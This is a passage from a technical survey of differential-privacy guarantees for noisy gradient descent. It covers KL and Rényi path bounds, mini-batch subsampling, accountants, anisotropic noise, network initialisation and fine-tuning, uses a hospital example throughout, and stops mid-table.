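Doubling either the noise level or the number of patients divides the bound by four if everything else stays the same. The bound grows linearly with the training time T because a constant difference between the gradients moves the two means apart in proportion to T, while the standard deviation of the noise grows only as √T. The KL divergence depends on the squared ratio of the two, which is proportional to T. The number of steps matters only through T, so 2,000 steps of size 0.01 have the same bound as 1,000 steps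 of size 0.02.

The expectation in the identity is over training on D alone, so the hospital can estimate the KL divergence for a particular patient without training on D′. For the reverse divergence, KL(p′‖p), the expectation is over training on D′. To estimate the first divergence, the hospital trains on D several times and records how far apart the gradients of the patient's record and the replacement are along the way. If the average squared difference is a tenth of (S/n)², the KL divergence is a tenth of the bound. For neural networks, this average depends on the architecture and the initialisation, and it can be finite even when S is infinite.

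### The Rényi version

The Rényi divergence of order α between the two Gaussians in a single step is α times the KL divergence. To add the steps up, one needs the bound on each step to hold from every possible starting point, as in the composition rule that *Convergence of Langevin Monte Carlo in Chi-Squared and Renyi Divergence* (2020) takes from Mironov. An average over the path is no longer enough, because the Rényi divergence gives extra weight to the paths with the largest privacy losses. With sensitivity S/n, each step multiplies the average of (p/p′)^α by at most exp(α(α − 1)ηS²/(4σ²n²)). Taking logarithms and dividing by α − 1 gives

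R_α(paths) ≤ αS²T / (4σ²n²).

Several groups have derived this bound in different ways. Bertazzi, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Differential privacy guarantees of Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms*, apply Girsanov's theorem to a diffusion whose gradient is held fixed between update times. This covers noisy gradient descent exactly, with no restriction on the step size. *Differentially Private Sampling from Rashomon Sets, and the Universality of Langevin Diffusion* avoids stochastic calculus by adding up Gaussian steps and letting the step size go to zero. Its diffusion has a fixed noise level and multiplies the gradient by a constant β, and its bound is αβ²Δ²t/4, where Δ is the gradient sensitivity. Setting β = 1/σ² and t = σ²T recovers the formula above. The paper also points out that, because the bound covers the whole path, the hospital can publish averages of the parameters over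 training with no further privacy loss.

Chourasia and colleagues get the same formula for the final model alone. They show that the Rényi divergence between the two current distributions grows at a rate of at most αS²/(4σ²n²) minus a nonnegative term. Dropping that term gives a bound that grows linearly with time. They keep it to derive their result for strongly convex losses.

The Rényi bound is proportional to α, so the conversion ε = κ + 2√(κ log(1/δ)) from the previous section applies, with κ = S²T/(4σ²n²). Bertazzi and colleagues derive the same ε directly from the tail of the privacy loss. The table shows how the guarantees in the running example weaken as training gets longer. The advantage column uses the smaller of the Pinsker and Bretagnolle-Huber bounds.

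| Steps | KL bound (nats) | Limit on membership advantage | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.008 | 0.063 | 0.61 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.8 | 0.63 | 6.9 |
| 250,000 | 2 | 0.93 | 11.6 |

### Random mini-batches

Most training runs compute each gradient on a random mini-batch of b records. When the patient's record is in the batch, replacing it can move the batch average by S/b, which is n/b times its effect on the full average. Bertazzi and colleagues bound the path as if this could happen at every step, so b replaces n in the KL bound, which becomes S²T/(4σ²b²). With batches of 50 in the running example, the bound is 80 nats, which is too large to be useful. They expect using the randomness of the batches would give better bounds, but leave it out for simplicity.

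A given record is in only a fraction b/n of the batches. If the attacker knows which records went into each batch, the chain rule averages over the batches, and those without the patient's record contribute nothing. This gives

KL(paths and batches) ≤ (b/n) · S²T/(4σ²b²) = S²T/(4σ²nb),

or 0.8 nats for batches of 50.

Keeping the batches secret helps much more, an effect known as privacy amplification by subsampling. The attacker then sees an update from a mixture of distributions. With probability 1 − b/n the batch does not include the record, and the update has the same distribution under D and D′. Only the rest of the mixture differs, so the relative difference between the two densities is of order b/n. For densities this close, the KL divergence is about half the average squared relative difference, so it is of order (b/n)². This cancels the factor (n/b)² from a record's larger effect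 on its batch, and the bound returns to roughly its full-batch value.

It depends on having enough noise in each step. Let v be the squared ratio of the largest shift, ηS/b, to the standard deviation of the noise in the step. For batches of fixed size, Bok (2026), in *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?*, gives the Rényi divergence of one step as

α(e^v − e^(v/2))(b/n)²

plus terms of order (b/n)³. When v is small, this is close to αv/2 times (b/n)², which is the full-batch value. When v is large, the exponential takes over. The next table applies the three calculations to a thousand steps of the running example, with the same noise per step throughout.

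| Batch size | KL bound if the record could be in every batch | KL bound if the attacker knows the batches | KL bound if the batches are secret (leading term) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (all records) | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 50 | 80 | 0.8 | 0.009 |
| 20 | 500 | 2 | 0.017 |

At a batch size of 10, the next term in the expansion is already larger than the first, so the formula no longer gives a usable figure.

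Wu and colleagues' bound for mini-batch training, αG²t/n², depends on n in the same way as the full-batch bound. Its constant is four times the full-batch constant for the same gradients, and it holds only up to a maximum order that depends on the noise and the sampling rate. This limits its use for very small δ, where the conversion requires high orders. Wu and colleagues assume Poisson sampling, in which each record enters the batch independently. Bok reports that, for fixed-size batches, Birrell and colleagues removed a similar factor of about four from an older bound by Wang, Balle and Kasiviswanathan.

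### How accountants combine the steps

In practice, developers do these calculations with programs called privacy accountants. A Rényi accountant finds the largest Rényi divergence that one step can have at a given order, multiplies it by the number of steps, and converts the total to an ε for the chosen δ. It repeats this for other orders and keeps the smallest ε. A lossless accountant uses the whole distribution of the privacy loss, or an equivalent representation. It convolves the distributions for the separate steps, usually numerically, and converts the result to ε and δ without further loss. Widely used libraries such as Opacus and JAX-Privacy offer accountants of this kind.

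With full batches, lossless accounting gives the better guarantee. The worst case for the whole path is equivalent to a single pair of Gaussians whose means are √(2κ) standard deviations apart. At κ = 0.008 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the exact ε for this pair is about 0.44, compared with 0.61 from the Rényi conversion used in the first table and 0.48 from the sharper conversion that Bok uses.

Bok shows that the order can reverse for mini-batches of fixed size when neighbouring datasets differ by a replaced record. Each type of accountant replaces the real pair of output distributions with a worst-case pair that is at least as easy to tell apart. A lossless accountant needs one pair that covers every threshold on the ratio between the two densities. The worst case has the record's shift only in the distribution under D for ratios above 1, and only in the distribution under D′ for ratios below 1. The accountant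 has to combine these two cases, and the resulting pair increasingly overstates the leakage as steps accumulate.

A Rényi accountant needs a worst case for only one order at a time. Bok proves that this worst case is a pair of two-dimensional Gaussian mixtures. Each mixture has one component centred at the origin, for batches without the record, and a second component for batches with it. The origin and the centres of the two second components form an isosceles triangle, so finding the exact worst case only requires searching over one number that describes the triangle's shape.

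In Bok's numerical comparisons, the lossless accountants sometimes gave a smaller ε for short training runs, but the new Rényi accountant gave the smaller ε as the number of steps grew. Bok also derives formulas for the limit of many steps with a low sampling rate. For the running example with batches of 50 and δ = 10⁻⁵, they give an ε of about 0.52 for the Rényi accountant and 0.53 for the lossless ones after 1,000 steps, and 6.7 and 7.1 after 100,000 steps. The improvement is modest here and specific to this sampling scheme and this definition of neighbouring datasets. It remains open whether a lossless accountant could avoid combining the two worst cases.

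### What the path bound assumes

None of these calculations requires the loss to be convex or training to converge. The number of parameters affects the bound only through the size of the gradients. The drift does not have to be the gradient of any function, so the bound also covers clipped gradients, with S = 2C for a clipping threshold C. The path bound is therefore much easier to apply to neural networks than most final-model bounds.

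Both runs must draw their initial parameters from the same distribution. If the hospital starts from a model already trained on the same patients, the divergence between the two possible starting models adds to the total.

The KL identity also gives a useful bound only if the mean squared gradient difference is finite. Ye and colleagues emphasise that this is a much weaker requirement than a limit on every gradient. Their continuous-time proof relies on Novikov's condition, which requires a certain exponential of the squared gradient difference to have a finite average. They argue that the condition holds over short enough intervals, but if the difference grows quickly with θ, the average can be infinite however short the interval. The discrete version avoids this problem because each step is exactly Gaussian given the one before.

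Finally, the noise must have the same covariance under D and D′. In continuous time, an attacker can compute the covariance from any stretch of the path, however short, by adding up the squares and products of its increments. If the covariance depended on the patient's record, the attacker could tell almost immediately which dataset the hospital had used, and the KL divergence would be infinite. In discrete time the divergence stays finite, but the formula for each step has extra terms that compare the two covariances.

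## Noise that differs between directions

Adding the same amount of noise to every parameter can be wasteful. If patients' records mostly pull on one part of a model, noise in the other parts costs accuracy and hides little. Borovykh and colleagues therefore study anisotropic noise, which is stronger in some directions of parameter space than in others. In the convention used so far, their diffusion is

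dθ = −∇L_D(θ) dt + (2V)^(1/2) dB,

where V is a matrix that may depend on θ and on the dataset. Setting V = σ²I gives equal noise in every direction. Training on D′ has its own matrix, V′.

A second reason to study this case is that training on random mini-batches already produces noise that is anisotropic and depends on the data. If we count that noise as privacy protection, V and V′ will generally differ.

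### Why the path bound breaks down

A continuous path determines its own noise covariance, so when V and V′ differ, some set of paths has probability one under D and zero under D′. The density ratio from Girsanov's theorem then does not exist, and the KL divergence between the two path distributions is infinite.

Backhoff and Bellotto (2024), in *Multidimensional specific relative entropy between continuous martingales*, study how the divergence grows as someone samples the path more finely. Take a single parameter with no gradient, and let r = V/V′. With N evenly spaced observations, the KL divergence is

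(N/2)(r − 1 − log r).

For r = 1.1 this is 0.0023 nats per observation, or 2.3 nats for 1,000 observations, and the total grows without limit as observations are added. An observer who sees only the endpoint has one observation, so the divergence is 0.0023 nats however long training lasts. The divergence between the final models can therefore be tiny even when the divergence between the paths is infinite, and analyzing the path cannot show that the final models are close.

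### Following the density instead

Borovykh and colleagues work with the densities p and p′ of the parameters at each time. The Fokker-Planck equation for training on D is now

∂p/∂t = ∇·( p (∇L_D + ∇·V + V∇log p) ),

where ∇·V is the vector of divergences of the rows of V. Let F = log(p/p′) be the privacy loss. Differentiating the KL divergence in time and integrating by parts gives

d/dt KL(p‖p′) = −E[∇F · V′∇F] − E[Φ · ∇F],

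with expectations under p and

Φ = ∇L_D − ∇L_D′ + ∇·(V − V′) + (V − V′)∇log p.

The first term on the right of the equation for KL is never positive, because noise tends to blur the difference between the two densities. The second can have either sign, but completing the square shows that −Φ · ∇F is at most ∇F · V′∇F + ¼ Φ · V′⁻¹Φ. The terms in ∇F cancel. If both runs start from the same distribution, what remains is

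KL(final models) ≤ ¼ ∫₀ᵀ E[Φ · V′⁻¹Φ] dt.

This is essentially their Theorem 2.2. They write the noise as Σ^(1/2)dB, so their Σ is 2V. The two covariance terms in their printed Φ are each missing a factor of ½ that the derivation requires.

If V and V′ are equal and constant, Φ is the difference between the two gradients, and with V = σ²I the bound equals the path identity from the previous section. The bound improves on that identity only when the covariances differ, but it then contains ∇log p, which has no known formula for a neural network. For a Gaussian over d parameters with standard deviation s, the average squared length of ∇log p is d/s², so the correction can be large in a big model or soon after training starts from a tightly concentrated distribution. In the one-parameter example above, a fixed starting point makes the bound infinite, although the true divergence is 0.0023.

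For strongly convex losses, Borovykh and colleagues also state a bound that holds uniformly in time. Its constants are doubtful, because they come from a Gibbs distribution whose exponent does not match the diffusion, and the bound stays above zero even when D and D′ are identical. The equation for KL leads to a version without the second problem. Suppose E[Φ · V′⁻¹Φ] never exceeds M, every direction has noise of at least v under D′, and p′ has a log-Sobolev constant of at least c throughout, which strong convexity can supply. Using half of the negative term to absorb Φ and the other half to pull the divergence down gives

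KL(final models) ≤ M/(2cv)

at all times. The direction with the least noise sets v, so a very uneven allocation can weaken this bound considerably.

### Dividing up a fixed amount of noise

Suppose V is the same for both datasets and has variances v₁, …, v_d along the coordinate axes. If replacing the patient's record shifts the gradient by a constant vector s, the bound is (T/4) Σ sᵢ²/vᵢ. The goal is to choose the variances that minimise this bound while keeping their total, Σ vᵢ, fixed.

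Holding the total Σ vᵢ fixed is a sensible way to hold accuracy fixed, at least for a quadratic loss, because once the diffusion has settled, the noise raises the average loss by exactly ½ Σ vᵢ, whatever the curvature in each direction.

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

(Σ |sᵢ|)² ≤ (Σ sᵢ²/vᵢ)(Σ vᵢ),

with equality when vᵢ is proportional to |sᵢ|. The best allocation therefore follows the size of the shift, and not its square. Compared with equal noise, it multiplies the KL bound by (Σ|sᵢ|)²/(d Σsᵢ²). For s = (10, 1) this factor is 121/202, or about 0.60. With many parameters it could be as small as 1/d, if the record affected only one of them.

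However, this allocation fits only one s. The table shows the sum Σ sᵢ²/vᵢ, with a total variance of 2, when another patient's record shifts the gradient by the same distance in a different direction.

| Noise variances | Shift of (10, 1) | Shift of (1, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 101 | 101 |
| 20/11 and 2/11 | 60.5 | 550.6 |

The second patient's bound is more than five times what it would be with equal noise. If the hospital knows only that a record can shift the gradient by at most a distance r, in any direction, the worst case is r² divided by the smallest vᵢ, so equal noise is optimal.

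Nikolov and Tang (2023), in *General Gaussian Noise Mechanisms and Their Optimality for Unbiased Mean Estimation*, solve the general problem for releasing an average, as each gradient step does. They consider ellipsoids, centered anywhere, that contain every value a record can take, and choose the one with the smallest sum of squared semi-axes. The best noise covariance is proportional to the matrix of that ellipsoid. If the set of possible values is a ball, the noise is equal in all directions. If it is a box with half-widths sᵢ, the variances are proportional to sᵢ, as in the design problem. The factor of 0.60 is therefore a real gain for a hospital that can guarantee that every possible record stays inside a box with half-widths 10 and 1. Nikolov and Tang also prove that no unbiased private method can do much better than Gaussian noise with this covariance.

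### Making the directions hold for everyone

Clipping can impose such a box, or at least an ellipsoid, on neural networks, which do not come with one. *GeoClip* (Gilani, Tasnim and colleagues, 2025) transforms each record's gradient into coordinates based on the covariance of the gradients, clips it there, adds equal noise in each coordinate, and transforms it back. In the original coordinates, the noise variance along each principal direction is proportional to √λᵢ, where λᵢ is the variance of the gradients in that direction. This is the same rule as before, since √λᵢ is the typical size of a gradient's deviation from the average. For a given limit on how often clipping occurs, it reduces the total noise by the same Cauchy-Schwarz factor. Whitening, which makes the noise variance proportional to λᵢ, needs as much total noise as treating all directions equally.

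The privacy guarantee holds for every record, however unusual, because clipping happens before the noise is added. But clipping reduces accuracy for unusual patients. For example, the best ellipsoid around the box with half-widths 10 and 1 has semi-axes of about 10.5 and 3.3. Clipping to this ellipsoid would shorten a gradient of length 10 along the short axis by two thirds, so the model would learn less from that patient.

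*Curvature-Aware Clipping* (2026) also lets the noise differ between directions, but it chooses the geometry to minimise a bound on the bias from clipping, while keeping the total noise variance equal to that of ordinary clipping. The resulting noise variance in each direction is again proportional to the square root of the gradients' second moment in that direction.

The hospital also has to learn the directions without looking at the private gradients, because the amount of noise can itself reveal data. Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith (2011) warn of this in *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis*, and *Individual Differential Privacy* (2016) illustrates it with medians. If five patients have test results 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, the median is 0 and replacing any single result leaves it at 0, so noise scaled to the largest possible change would be zero. If the results are 0,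 0, 0, 1 and 1, the median is also 0, but replacing one result could make it 1, so the published value would be noisy. An exact 0 therefore reveals that the hospital had the first dataset.

Gilani and colleagues avoid this by estimating the directions only from noisy gradients that the algorithm has already released. If the covariance depends directly on private gradients, the terms with V − V′ in Φ account for the leak in principle, but they still have to be bounded for every neighbouring pair. A calculation that uses only the gradient difference omits them.

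### The experiments

Borovykh and colleagues tested anisotropic noise on quadratic losses and on neural networks. One test used 1,000 images from FashionMNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. They trained models on neighbouring datasets with shared random seeds, and estimated δ by counting the examples on which the two models' predicted probabilities differed by more than the limit set by ε. At ε = 0.1, the estimated δ was 0.0012 with anisotropic noise and 0.0015 with isotropic noise. The worst loss was 0.14 with anisotropic noise and 0.35 with isotropic noise.

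The difference in loss is hard to attribute to a better choice of directions. No coordinate received more noise in the anisotropic runs than in the isotropic ones, so the total was lower, whereas the design problem holds it fixed. Less noise would be expected to lower the loss anyway. In one test on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, the isotropic run failed to converge. The noise was too strong for that run, and a model that has not learned its task is a poor baseline for judging a trade-off between privacy and accuracy.

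The estimated δ also differs from the δ in differential privacy, where a guarantee must cover every neighbouring pair and every set of outputs, including those that no experiment sampled. Sharing seeds creates a further problem because both models in a pair then receive the same noise. For a loss that is linear in θ, this noise would cancel from the comparison, so the two parameter vectors would be equally far apart at any noise level, even though the true KL divergence falls as the noise grows. The estimate therefore measures how sensitive training is to one record when both runs receive the same noise, a comparison that an attacker cannot make.

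The same caution applies to their table of results for different batch sizes. A batch of 1,000 is the whole dataset, so this setting has no mini-batch noise and serves as the baseline for the others. With shared seeds, however, the two runs also draw matching batches, so the estimate leaves out any uncertainty an attacker would have from not knowing the batches.

### Whether mini-batch noise protects anyone

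When batches of b records are much smaller than the dataset, the random choice of batch adds a covariance of about η²C/b to each update, where C is the covariance of the individual records' gradients. In the Langevin convention, this corresponds to V = ηC/(2b). Smaller batches and larger steps both increase this noise, but it doesn't necessarily protect privacy.

But C has nonzero variance in at most n − 1 directions. With 5,000 patients and a million parameters, at least 995,001 directions get no mini-batch noise. If a record's gradient points partly into those directions, no mini-batch noise masks its effect on the parameters there. Theorem 2.2 does not apply here, because V′ has no inverse. If the model fits every record so well that all the individual gradients are zero, the mini-batch noise disappears in every direction.

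An attacker who sees the whole path and knows every record but one can exploit this with linear algebra. The attacker computes the known records' gradients at the current parameters and checks whether the next update is a combination of them. If it isn't, the unknown record was in the batch, and the attacker can test candidates for it. With batches of 50 from 5,000 records, a given record has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 random batches. The KL divergence is infinite because some updates possible under D are impossible under D′.

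An attacker who sees only the final model, and knows neither the initial parameters nor the batches, cannot run this check. Hyland and Tople (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Intrinsic Privacy of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, tried to measure the protection in this setting. They trained logistic regression models and small neural networks on four datasets, roughly 10,000 to 26,000 times for each combination, varying the random seed and swapping single records. Changing the seed almost always moved the final weights further than changing a record did.

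They then treated the final weights as Gaussian, with the same variance in every direction, and converted the ratio of record effect to seed effect into an ε. For logistic regression, ε was between 3.95 and 23.10 when they used a theoretical limit on one record's effect, and between 1.25 and 4.22 when they used the largest effect they observed. For the neural networks, which had only 511 to 817 parameters, ε was between about 43 and 87. Hyland and Tople note that the theorem behind the conversion does not hold for ε above 1, so these figures are only indicative.

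Under the same Gaussian assumption, the observed effects correspond to a KL divergence of about 0.015 nats for logistic regression on their largest dataset and about 59 nats for the network on a two-class version of CIFAR-10. The network figure may be too high because it comes from pairs of runs with the same seed. Unstable training can make such runs diverge without giving an attacker who lacks the seed an equally clear signal. However, pooling the variance of all parameters hides the directions with little noise, where a record would be easiest to detect.

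LoRA fine-tunes a model by training two small matrices whose product is added to a large weight matrix. One of the two starts from random values. Hu, Düngler and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA and Privacy*, proved that in a variant where this random matrix stays fixed, its randomness alone similarly fails to give differential privacy, because neighbouring datasets can produce update distributions that do not overlap at all. They ran 2,000 trials on CIFAR-10 with an attacker who knew all the other records and chose the one to be detected. The attack's AUC was above 0.99 at every matrix size they tried. Adding Gaussian noise makes the distributions overlap, and the random matrix can then strengthen the privacy guarantee beyond what the noise alone would give.

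Existing proofs mostly show that the extra randomness from mini-batches does little harm once enough noise is added. *Privacy of SGD under Gaussian or Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2024) gives guarantees for noisy mini-batch training that are very similar to those for full batches, with ε = 0 and δ of order log(n)/n, though the mini-batch noise makes the proof harder. One of the guarantees that Bertazzi and colleagues prove for noisy mini-batch training does not improve as the dataset grows. They describe the effect of batch size and dataset size in that setting as an open problem.

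## Network width, depth and initialisation

If the hospital clips each record's gradient at length C, the gradient sensitivity is at most 2C/n and the path bound becomes

KL(paths) ≤ C²T/(n²σ²).

This formula does not depend on the network, so a two-layer model and a hundred-layer model get the same guarantee if C, the noise level and the training time are the same. Their actual leakage may be very different. Most gradients in one network may be much shorter than C, so that the true divergence is far below the bound. If clipping shortens nearly every gradient, as it may in another network, training no longer minimises the loss the hospital chose.

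Ye and colleagues study training without clipping to see how the architecture itself affects privacy leakage. The path identity requires only the mean squared gradient difference, which they bound for fully connected networks with Gaussian initial weights and ReLU units. These units leave positive inputs unchanged and output zero otherwise.

### How the gradient difference grows

Let g(θ) be the difference between the average-loss gradients on D and D′. At the start of training, its mean square depends only on the initial distribution and the two records that differ, so one can calculate it in advance. This becomes harder once the parameters move.

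Lemma 3.2 in Ye and colleagues' paper handles this with a smoothness assumption. When the parameters move a distance u, any one record's gradient may change by at most Hu or a fixed amount a, whichever is larger. The constant a is there because of ReLU units, which can switch on or off after a tiny change in the weights and make the gradient jump. Only movement within the subspace spanned by the training gradients counts towards u. Call the dimension of this subspace r. With the constants worked out for a replaced record, the lemma gives

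∫₀ᵀ E‖g(θₜ)‖² dt ≤ 2T·E‖g(θ₀)‖² + (8H²Q/(n²h)) · ((e^(hT) − 1)/h − T) + 8a²T/n²,

where h = 2 + H² and Q = E‖∇L_D(θ₀)‖² + 2σ²r + a². Dividing by 4σ² turns this into a bound on KL.

Up to a factor of two, the term 2T·E‖g(θ₀)‖² equals the leakage that would occur if the gradient difference kept its initial size. The factor comes from splitting g(θₜ) into its initial value and the change since then.

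The exponential term accounts for how far the parameters drift from their initial values. This drift comes from the initial gradient, the noise, and the change in the gradient caused by the movement itself. The last of these creates a feedback loop, because the gradient may grow as the parameters move further, and a larger gradient may move them faster. The assumption doesn't rule out exponential growth, so the bound has to allow for it.

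Noise adds 2σ²r to Q, since each of the r directions contributes 2σ² per unit of time. Dividing by 4σ² cancels the σ², so adding noise does not reduce this part of the bound. In a large network, r could be as large as the number of parameters.

The last term, 8a²T/n², is the price of the jumps. It grows only linearly with time.

For short training runs, the drift term is proportional to T² and the initial difference dominates. For long runs, the lemma is of little use. In the running example, T = 20 and e^(hT) is at least e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷, which only an extremely small H could offset. The lemma is more useful for identifying where leakage can come from than for computing it.

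### Linearised networks

To get usable numbers, Ye and colleagues replace the network f by its linear approximation around the initial parameters,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

This model reasonably describes some very wide networks, whose parameters hardly move during training. It is still nonlinear in x, but the gradient of its output with respect to the parameters stays fixed.

Take a network with one output and the logistic loss, whose derivative with respect to the output is always between −1 and 1. A record's loss gradient is then never longer than ‖∇f(x; θ₀)‖, however long training lasts. Let B be a bound on the mean square of this length over random initialisations. The mean squared gradient difference is at most 4B/n² at every moment, and the path identity gives

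KL(paths) ≤ BT/(n²σ²).

Ye and colleagues print twice this value because of the error in their constant for the path identity. The formula matches the one for clipped training, with B in place of C². A network with B = 100 therefore has the same KL bound as one trained with a clipping threshold of 10.

For a network with K layers, of widths m₁, …, m_K, whose inputs have squared length at most d (the input dimension), the constant is

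B = d · ∏ᵢ (βᵢmᵢ/2) · Σₗ (β_K/βₗ),

where βₗ is the variance of the initial weights in layer l, the product runs over the K − 1 hidden layers, and the sum over all K layers.

Passing through hidden layer i multiplies a signal's expected squared length by βᵢmᵢ/2. Each of the layer's mᵢ units receives an input with variance βᵢ times the squared length of the incoming vector, and ReLU halves the mean square. The gradient with respect to one layer's weights is the product of the signal from the layers below and the output's sensitivity to that layer, which depends on the layers above. The gradient's size therefore depends on the weight variance of every layer except that one, which is why the sum divides by βₗ.

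The common initialisation schemes differ only in βₗ. The table gives B for one output when the width and input dimension are both 1,024. The last column gives the KL bound for a thousand steps of the running example, where T/(n²σ²) is 0.002.

| Scheme | Weight variance in layer l | B, 5 layers | B, 10 layers | B, 20 layers | KL bound, 10 layers (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | 1/mₗ₋₁ | 320 | 20 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
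| Xavier | 2/(mₗ₋₁ + mₗ) | 576 | 38 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| He | 2/mₗ₋₁ | 5,120 | 10,240 | 20,480 | 20 |
| NTK | 2/mₗ (last layer: 1) | 2.1 million | 4.7 million | 10 million | 9,400 |

For a ten-layer network, Pinsker's inequality limits the membership advantage to 0.14 under LeCun initialisation and 0.19 under Xavier. The bounds for He and NTK initialisation are too large to give a useful limit.

### Why width hurts and depth sometimes helps

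With hidden layers of equal width m, the constant for He initialisation simplifies to m(K − 1) + d. The hidden vectors have m entries of roughly constant size, so their squared length grows in proportion to m, and so do the squared gradients of the weights that act on them. The constant is (m(K − 1) + d)/2^(K−1) for LeCun initialisation and d(m(K − 1)/2 + 1) for NTK initialisation. All three constants grow linearly with width.

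Under Xavier initialisation, more width still makes the bound worse, but the effect is milder and has a limit. The first-layer variance falls as the layer gets wider, so the length of the hidden vectors eventually levels off. At ten layers, B rises from 38 at width 1,024 to 49 at width 2,048, and it would approach 72 in an infinitely wide network.

Depth works differently because each layer multiplies the signal by a factor. LeCun weights preserve the signal's size in a network without ReLU. With ReLU, each hidden layer halves the mean square, so after nine hidden layers it has shrunk by a factor of 512. The number of layers contributing to the gradient grows only linearly, which is too slow to offset this exponential shrinkage. Xavier initialisation behaves similarly when the widths are equal. He initialisation doubles the weight variance to offset the halving, so the signal keeps its size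 and each additional layer adds its own gradients to the total.

The 20-layer LeCun network has a tiny B because its gradients vanish. Its output barely changes with its parameters, which makes a patient's record hard to detect but also makes the network hard to train. If networks were compared on leakage alone, one that learns nothing would rank well.

### Accuracy at a fixed KL budget

Ye and colleagues therefore also bound the excess empirical risk, the gap between the final training loss and the lowest achievable loss, when the KL divergence may not exceed a budget κ. The derivation is short because the linearised network's loss is convex. Let R be the squared distance from the initial parameters to a near-optimal solution, again counting only directions that the gradients span.

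Convexity makes the squared distance to the solution shrink at a rate of at least twice the current excess loss. Noise pushes the other way, adding 2σ²r per unit of time. Integrating over training shows that the parameters, averaged over the whole run, have an expected excess loss of at most

R/(2T) + σ²r

above that of the near-optimal solution. Each record's gradient always points along the same line, so r is at most n. Spending the whole budget means setting σ² = BT/(κn²), and the best training time then gives

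excess loss ≤ √(2BR/(κn)).

Longer training brings the parameters closer to the solution but requires more noise for the same κ, so the best training time T is finite. As with any path bound, publishing the averaged parameters causes no extra privacy loss.

The architecture affects this bound through the product BR. Ye and colleagues conclude that the trade-off depends on the initialisation much as the privacy bound does, with depth helping under LeCun and Xavier but not under He or NTK.

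There is reason to doubt this advantage. If the network has to change its output on a record by an amount a, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality requires the parameters to move a squared distance of at least a²/‖∇f(x; θ₀)‖², which grows as the gradient shrinks. Suppose the gradients of the n records are orthogonal and all have squared length B. Then R = na²/B, and the bound becomes a√(2/κ), which does not depend on depth, width or initialisation. In this simple case, depth gives no benefit because the larger R of a deep LeCun network cancels the gain from its smaller B. The reported benefit relies on an approximate bound on R for very wide networks.

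In the same case, the guarantee is weak for small budgets. With a = 1 and κ = 0.008, the guarantee allows an excess loss of about 16, whereas a model that outputs zero for every patient has a logistic loss of log 2, or about 0.69. The bound falls below 0.69 only when κ exceeds 4 nats, which is far too much leakage for meaningful privacy.

### Measurements on real networks

Ye and colleagues also trained networks without linearising them, on the cars and planes in CIFAR-10. They ran noisy gradient descent six times in each setting for up to 50 epochs, and estimated the KL divergence between training paths on neighbouring datasets by averaging the squared gradient differences during training. They took the worst case over all the neighbouring datasets they could form by adding or removing one record, and this step requires no extra training runs.

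After 20 epochs, the estimates partly agreed with the theory. Under LeCun and Xavier initialisation, leakage fell with depth beyond about eight layers. After 50 epochs, leakage increased with depth under all the initialisation schemes.

The bounds for linearised networks cannot explain that reversal. They are all proportional to T, so the depth that looks better after 20 epochs should still look better after 50. In a real network the gradients change during training, and a deep network that starts with very small gradients may not keep them small. The drift term in Lemma 3.2 allows for this change but cannot be used to predict its size. A hospital that chose a deep LeCun network because its B is small could therefore lose that advantage during training.

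The estimates come with no guarantee. Six runs can miss rare paths with very large gradients, which might dominate the average. The neighbouring datasets include only collected pictures, not every possible record. The absolute values are also hard to compare with other work because the step size is 0.01 in the text but 0.001 in a figure caption.

### A bad draw of the initial weights

The constant B is also an average over initialisations, but the hospital draws its initial weights only once. Suppose the squared gradient length is 10 in 999 of 1,000 draws and 10,000 in the other. The average is about 20, as for the ten-layer LeCun network, and the KL bound in the running example is 0.04 nats. After the unlucky draw, the bound for that run is 20 nats. An attacker who sees the whole path also sees the initial weights, and so knows which case it is. The 0.04-nat bound is still correct, but it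 averages many safe runs with a rare run that reveals far more.

In a linearised network, fixing the initial weights limits the length of every record's gradient, so the Rényi version of the path bound applies with S equal to twice the largest ‖∇f(x; θ₀)‖ over all permitted inputs. The hospital can bound this maximum from the weight matrices alone and draw new initial weights if the bound is too high. This check uses no patient data, so the distribution of starting weights is still the same for both candidate datasets. In real networks, gradients can grow after initialisation, so the check doesn't guarantee that they stay limited during training. Clipping remains the straightforward way to get a guarantee that covers every run.

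### Fine-tuning from a pretrained model

Many developers start noisy training from pretrained weights, instead of random ones, for most of the network. They pretrain on public data without noise, and use noisy training only to adapt the network to the private records. If the public data contain none of the patients, the starting point adds nothing to the divergence. *On the Convergence of Differentially-Private Fine-tuning* (2024) cites an experiment with the language model GPT-2 in which public pretraining raised a text-quality score (BLEU) from 24 to 63 and lowered ε from 41 to 6.

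The new task usually needs a new final layer, or head, which starts from random weights. *Characterizing the Training Dynamics of Private Fine-Tuning with Langevin Diffusion* (Ke, Hou and colleagues, 2025) shows that a random head can damage the pretrained part of the network. With clipping and the same noise, fine-tuning the whole network has the same privacy bound as training only the head, so the choice between them depends on which gives the better model.

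The 2024 paper, an earlier version of the same work, uses a two-layer linear network that makes the problem easy to see. Let W be the pretrained matrix that turns an input into k features, and v the head, so that the prediction is v · Wx. With a squared loss, the gradient with respect to W for one record is

(v · Wx − y) v xᵀ.

Every column of this matrix is a multiple of v. If v is random, the first updates push the features in a direction unrelated to the task. Ke and colleagues prove that training the head alone before training the whole network reduces this distortion, because v already suits the features when they start to change.

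Noise is a second reason to train the head first. Training only the head v adds noise to k parameters, and in the earlier version's bound this noise increases the final loss by at most kσ². Training W as well adds noise to another kd parameters, where d is the input dimension, and the corresponding term grows with d. However, head-only training cannot improve poor features, which limits how far it can reduce the loss. In theory, then, training only the head is better when the noise is strong and the features are good.

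Ke and colleagues tested this with ordinary DP-SGD. They pretrained a ResNet-50, an image network with about 26 million parameters, on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 for ten epochs. The two-phase runs spent five epochs on the head and five on the whole network. The table shows test accuracy in per cent. The noise scale follows the DP-SGD convention, not the Langevin one.

| Noise scale | Head only | Head, then whole network | Whole network |
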